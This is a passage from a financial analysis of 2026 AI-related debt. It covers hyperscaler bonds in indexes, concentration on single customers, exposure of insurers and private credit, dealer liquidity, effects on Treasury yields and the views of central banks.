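Suppose an index contains $1,000 billion of bonds and one company owes $50 billion of that. A $10 billion passive fund tracking the index holds $500 million of the company's bonds. If the company sells another $50 billion, its weight in the index rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and the fund must hold about $952 million of the company's bonds. Unless the fund receives new money, it has to sell about $452 million of other companies' bonds to buy them, whatever its managers think of the borrower.

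The hyperscalers are still a fairly small part of the market. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) put six of them, including SpaceX, at about 4.5% of ICE BofA's US corporate index. The Japanese bank MUFG estimated that AI-related sectors made up 18% of the investment-grade index at the end of 2025, more than any other group except banks, according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down*. The 18% presumably includes many chipmakers and other suppliers.

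Long-term bond investors are more exposed to the hyperscalers. TwentyFour found that 31% of the hyperscalers' recent debt matures in more than 26 years, compared with 13% for the index. If their older bonds have similar maturities, hyperscalers account for about 11% of the longest bonds in the index. A pension fund that tracks an index of those bonds would have more than twice as large a share of its money in hyperscalers as a fund that tracks the whole market.

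Bloomberg's main US corporate bond index accepts an unregistered bond only if the company has promised to register it with the SEC later. This excludes data-centre bonds sold as "144A-for-life", which carry no such promise. Funds that track the index don't have to buy these bonds, so the borrowers rely more on insurers and active managers. Index weights can also understate an investor's exposure to a company. A fund could hold Meta's bonds at their index weight and also own excluded notes from a Meta-backed SPV.

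### Several deals that depend on one customer

Schmedders noted that Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. An investor might own Microsoft's shares, CoreWeave's bonds and part of a fund that builds data centres for Microsoft. These investments belong to different categories, but all three could lose value if Microsoft decided it needed less computing capacity.

This can happen without a default. If Microsoft cut its plans but honoured its existing contracts, CoreWeave would still get the income it was owed. But investors would expect less business after those contracts ended, so CoreWeave's bonds would probably fall and its next loan would cost more. A mild example occurred when S&P turned negative on Meta and on the SPVs behind both of its campuses.

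Hepp pointed out that different parties can classify the same contract differently. A cloud company counts a long-term computing agreement as future sales, its lender counts it as security for a loan, and the customer counts it as a purchase commitment. A pension fund might report 4% of its money in technology shares, 1% in private credit, 1% in infrastructure and 1% in property debt. If all of these investments depended on demand for AI computing, 7% of the fund would be exposed to that demand.

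Loans that depend on the same customer are much less dangerous when that customer is financially strong. Hepp observed that a data centre with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its debts while technology shares fall. In May, an advisory panel to the New York Fed (2026) drew a similar distinction between hyperscalers, for which AI is one part of a broader business, and companies that do only AI, which need large amounts of capital to win or defend their place in the market. A lender whose loans all depend on Microsoft is therefore mainly exposed to falling prices, while one whose loans all depend on OpenAI has more reason to worry about missed payments.

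### Insurers and private credit funds

Officials at the Bank for International Settlements warned in March that off-balance-sheet deals "strengthen links between hyperscalers and non-bank investors", Bloomberg reported. In November, the Federal Reserve found that the riskier layers of data-centre debt belonged to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders, according to Lichtenberg. A business development company, or BDC, is a US fund that lends mainly to smaller companies, often with ordinary savers' money.

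Hepp tested what would happen if investors sharply lowered their view of AI. AI-linked shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, and lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the debt in the table above. Lenders' losses would fall first on private credit funds and specialised AI lenders, then reach pension plans, endowments, insurers owned by private equity firms and investors in BDCs. Banks would lose less because they mostly hold senior debt. Hepp called the fall in shares an illustration and did not estimate how likely it was.

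The danger to an insurer depends on how much it has borrowed or promised to policyholders. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital. If it has 5% of its assets in AI debt and loses a fifth of that, the $1 billion loss uses up an eighth of its capital. With 15% in AI debt, the loss would be $3 billion, or more than a third of its capital. It would still be solvent, but it would probably stop buying AI debt.

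The largest US life insurers have little room for mistakes. Their leverage was in the top quarter of its historical range in the spring, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and was still historically high in November, according to Yicai.

BDCs have a different weakness, because their investors may want their money back before the loans fall due. In May the Federal Reserve reported that some BDCs that don't trade on an exchange had restricted withdrawals after investors grew concerned about the quality of their assets. According to Orrick, the Fed described the overall risk to financial stability from further withdrawals as limited. In November, BDCs were still restricting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in.

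Suppose a $10 billion fund lets investors withdraw up to 5% of its value each quarter, and they ask for $1.2 billion. The fund pays out $500 million, and investors have to wait for the other $700 million. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell loans at poor prices, but the payout still leaves it with less money for new ones. A data-centre developer that needs to replace an old loan could then have trouble finding a lender, even if its tenant is still paying rent.

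Some private lenders also borrow from banks, so their losses can reach the banking system. Treasury Today reported that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook was concerned that complexity and ties to indebted financial firms gave unexpected losses more ways to spread. She did not regard private credit itself as the underlying risk.

### Few dealers to absorb heavy selling

Corporate bonds mostly trade through dealers, usually banks. Dealers buy bonds from sellers and hold them until they find another buyer. If a fund has to sell $200 million of 40-year bonds and dealers will take only $50 million, the fund has to cut the price until other investors buy the rest.

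BNY found some signs of strain. Dealers had sold more corporate bonds than they owned, although they would normally build up a stock when companies are selling so many. They may have lacked room on their balance sheets or expected prices to fall as more bonds arrived. Failed trades, in which one side does not deliver the bonds on time, had also increased in recent months.

Dealers have sold more corporate bonds than they own. This could help at the start of a sell-off, because they would eventually have to buy bonds to close their positions. But the data cover all corporate bonds together, and dealers that need to buy a bank's bonds won't necessarily want Oracle's.

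The Federal Reserve could intervene if dealers could not cope. In 2020 it set up programmes to buy corporate bonds, and the announcement did much to calm the market, although the Fed bought only $14 billion. BNY thought the Fed would be very reluctant to do this again under Kevin Warsh, its current chair.

BNY nonetheless saw "no immediate cause for alarm". The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was still narrow, a sign that investors could trade easily. PIMCO had also sold roughly $14 billion of its Hyperion and Oracle debt by late October. That is good evidence that large holders could find buyers in calm conditions, but PIMCO chose when to sell. Selling would have been much harder if other large holders had been selling at the same time.

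### How AI bonds compete with government debt

A pension fund that has to make payments in 30 years wants bonds that last about as long. It can buy US government bonds, known as Treasuries, or long corporate bonds that pay more. Sebastian Mallaby noted in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that a Meta bond due in 2066 yielded over 7%, about 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points more than 30-year Treasuries. If enough funds choose Meta's bonds, the government has to offer a higher yield to sell its own.

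Some buyers add to the pressure by hedging. An investor who wants the extra yield on Meta's bond but fears a general rise in interest rates can sell Treasuries of similar maturity. As TwentyFour pointed out, a large corporate bond sale can attract money that might have gone to the government and also lead investors to sell Treasuries.

#### What JPMorgan's 68% measures

Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt so far in 2026, including the debt of special-purpose vehicles whose data-centre leases the companies backed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*). He put the long-term part at $303 billion in "ten-year equivalents", or about 68% of the U.S. government's new long-term borrowing.

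A ten-year equivalent is the amount of ten-year debt that would gain or lose as much as a given bond when interest rates change. At 2026 yields, $1 billion of 30-year bonds counts as roughly $1.9 billion, and $1 billion of two-year notes as about $0.24 billion. It is a sensible measure of the interest-rate risk investors have to take on. The 68% implies that the government's new long-term borrowing came to about $446 billion in ten-year equivalents.

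Cembalest's 68% is the size of the AI companies' new debt relative to the Treasury's. Tiarsmith's summary wrongly describes the companies as "absorbing" that share of Treasury borrowing, but the government still sold all its bonds. The share is probably so high because the government funds much of its deficit of almost $2 trillion a year with short-term debt, which barely counts in ten-year equivalents. The AI companies' $320 billion is also only 1% of the almost $32 trillion of Treasuries that investors already hold.

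#### How much of the rise in yields came from AI

TwentyFour put the 30-year Treasury yield at 5.25%, about 40 basis points higher than at the start of the year. The AI companies sold $303 billion of the combined $749 billion of new long-term debt, or about 40%. If that supply caused the whole increase in the yield, and each borrower contributed in proportion to what it sold, the AI companies would account for about 16 basis points.

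The true effect was probably well below that, because supply was only one reason for the rise. TwentyFour also blamed persistent inflation and weaker demand from Japanese investors, who could now earn attractive yields at home. Investors were also expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. The estimate could be too low if investors had long expected the government's borrowing and only the AI companies' borrowing surprised them, but that effect would have to outweigh all the other causes.

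Long-term government yields also rose considerably in Europe, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributed this to inflation and concern about public finances. Duquerroy and colleagues found no evidence that technology companies' bonds had pushed up euro area government yields. Yields can therefore rise a lot without much AI borrowing, which makes it hard to treat AI borrowing as the main cause of the rise in the United States.

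Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless suggested that AI companies sell medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones. The Treasury also doubled its purchases of its own long-term bonds to at least $4 billion per operation. Mallaby argued that Bessent had the problem backwards, and that the government's deficits were making it more expensive for companies to invest. Both effects can happen at once, but the government borrows far more.

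Even a small effect on Treasury yields reaches people who own no AI debt, because mortgage rates tend to follow the ten-year yield. An extra 10 basis points on a $400,000 mortgage adds about $400 in interest in the first year.

#### Higher costs for other companies

AI borrowing may have raised Treasury yields slightly, but there is little evidence so far that it has widened spreads for companies outside the sector. BNY found that US investment-grade spreads were close to their narrowest since the pandemic. In the euro area, demand for local companies' bonds has stayed strong throughout 2026, although some companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same day as a hyperscaler.

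Other companies seem to have responded by borrowing for shorter periods. BNY noted that they were avoiding very long bonds because of the high yields, while hyperscalers accounted for a third of all new bonds of 30 years or more. Hyperscalers can better afford those yields because, according to TwentyFour, they have earned an average of 17.75% a year on their invested capital over 20 years, so borrowing at 5.5% to 7% still looks worthwhile. If yields keep rising, other companies may cancel projects such as new factories long before hyperscalers cancel data centres.

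Companies with weak credit have fewer choices when their loans fall due. The Bank of England found that they were facing higher refinancing costs, EconoTimes reported.

### What central banks concluded

The central banks were more worried about investment funds and insurers than about banks. The Federal Reserve described the US banking system as sound and resilient in November, and its annual stress test covers large banks' exposures. But the Fed warned that big technology companies might have to absorb the losses of weaker ones, and so had more at risk than their balance sheets showed.

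Federal Reserve officials differed in emphasis. In August, New York Fed president John Williams told Reuters that borrowers with high earnings were managing the increase in debt and that he was "not as worried" about its effect on financial stability (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). In November, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, warned that complex financing made it harder to judge whether the other party to a deal could pay (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026)). Michael Barr said the companies' off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than their recorded debt (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)). The three views don't necessarily conflict, because Williams was talking about debt that investors could see.

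In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 in the spring. Both groups were small, and some contacts were thinking of share prices or cyberattacks more than debt.

The European Central Bank (ECB) did not think euro area banks had a material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but it warned that losses could still reach them through their close links with funds and insurers. Rules to protect the whole financial system are less developed for those firms, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Duquerroy and colleagues, giving their own views rather than the ECB's, judged in August that the effects on other companies' access to the bond market were limited so far and that the impact on investors' portfolios was "not substantial".

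In November, the Bank of England was concerned that joint ventures, SPVs and circular financing could hide who would bear a loss. It is running an exercise to test how private markets would cope with a severe shock, and plans an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter. The exercise should give a better picture of private lenders than any estimate available in December 2026.

### What would keep losses contained

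The strongest hyperscalers could absorb large losses before their lenders lost anything. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each owed less than a year's EBITDA in the summer, so a failed data centre would reduce their profits without threatening their ability to repay. Oracle and companies such as CoreWeave could absorb much less.

AI lenders are also less likely than the banks of 2008 to have to sell in a hurry. If a trader buys $100 million of bonds with $95 million of overnight loans, a 5% fall in price wipes out the trader's own money, and the lenders will want theirs back at once. A pension fund that bought the same bonds with its members' savings can wait for the borrower to repay. Hepp found that many AI infrastructure lenders don't rely heavily on short-term funding, and expected that losses would emerge slowly through delayed projects, lower valuations and difficulty replacing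 old loans.

Slow losses are less likely to cause a panic, but they are harder to spot. A private loan may trade so rarely that a fund that holds it keeps reporting nearly the full value long after the borrower's finances have weakened. Savers who leave the fund early would then get too much for their shares, at the expense of those who stay.

The risk of losses also depends on how quickly borrowers repay. Adrian (2026) warned at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra that chips and data centres could become obsolete before companies had paid off the debt that financed them. The SPV in Broadcom's first deal is due to repay most of its debt within about five years. Hyperion's lenders will wait much longer. By the estimate given earlier, they will still be owed about $24 billion in 2033.
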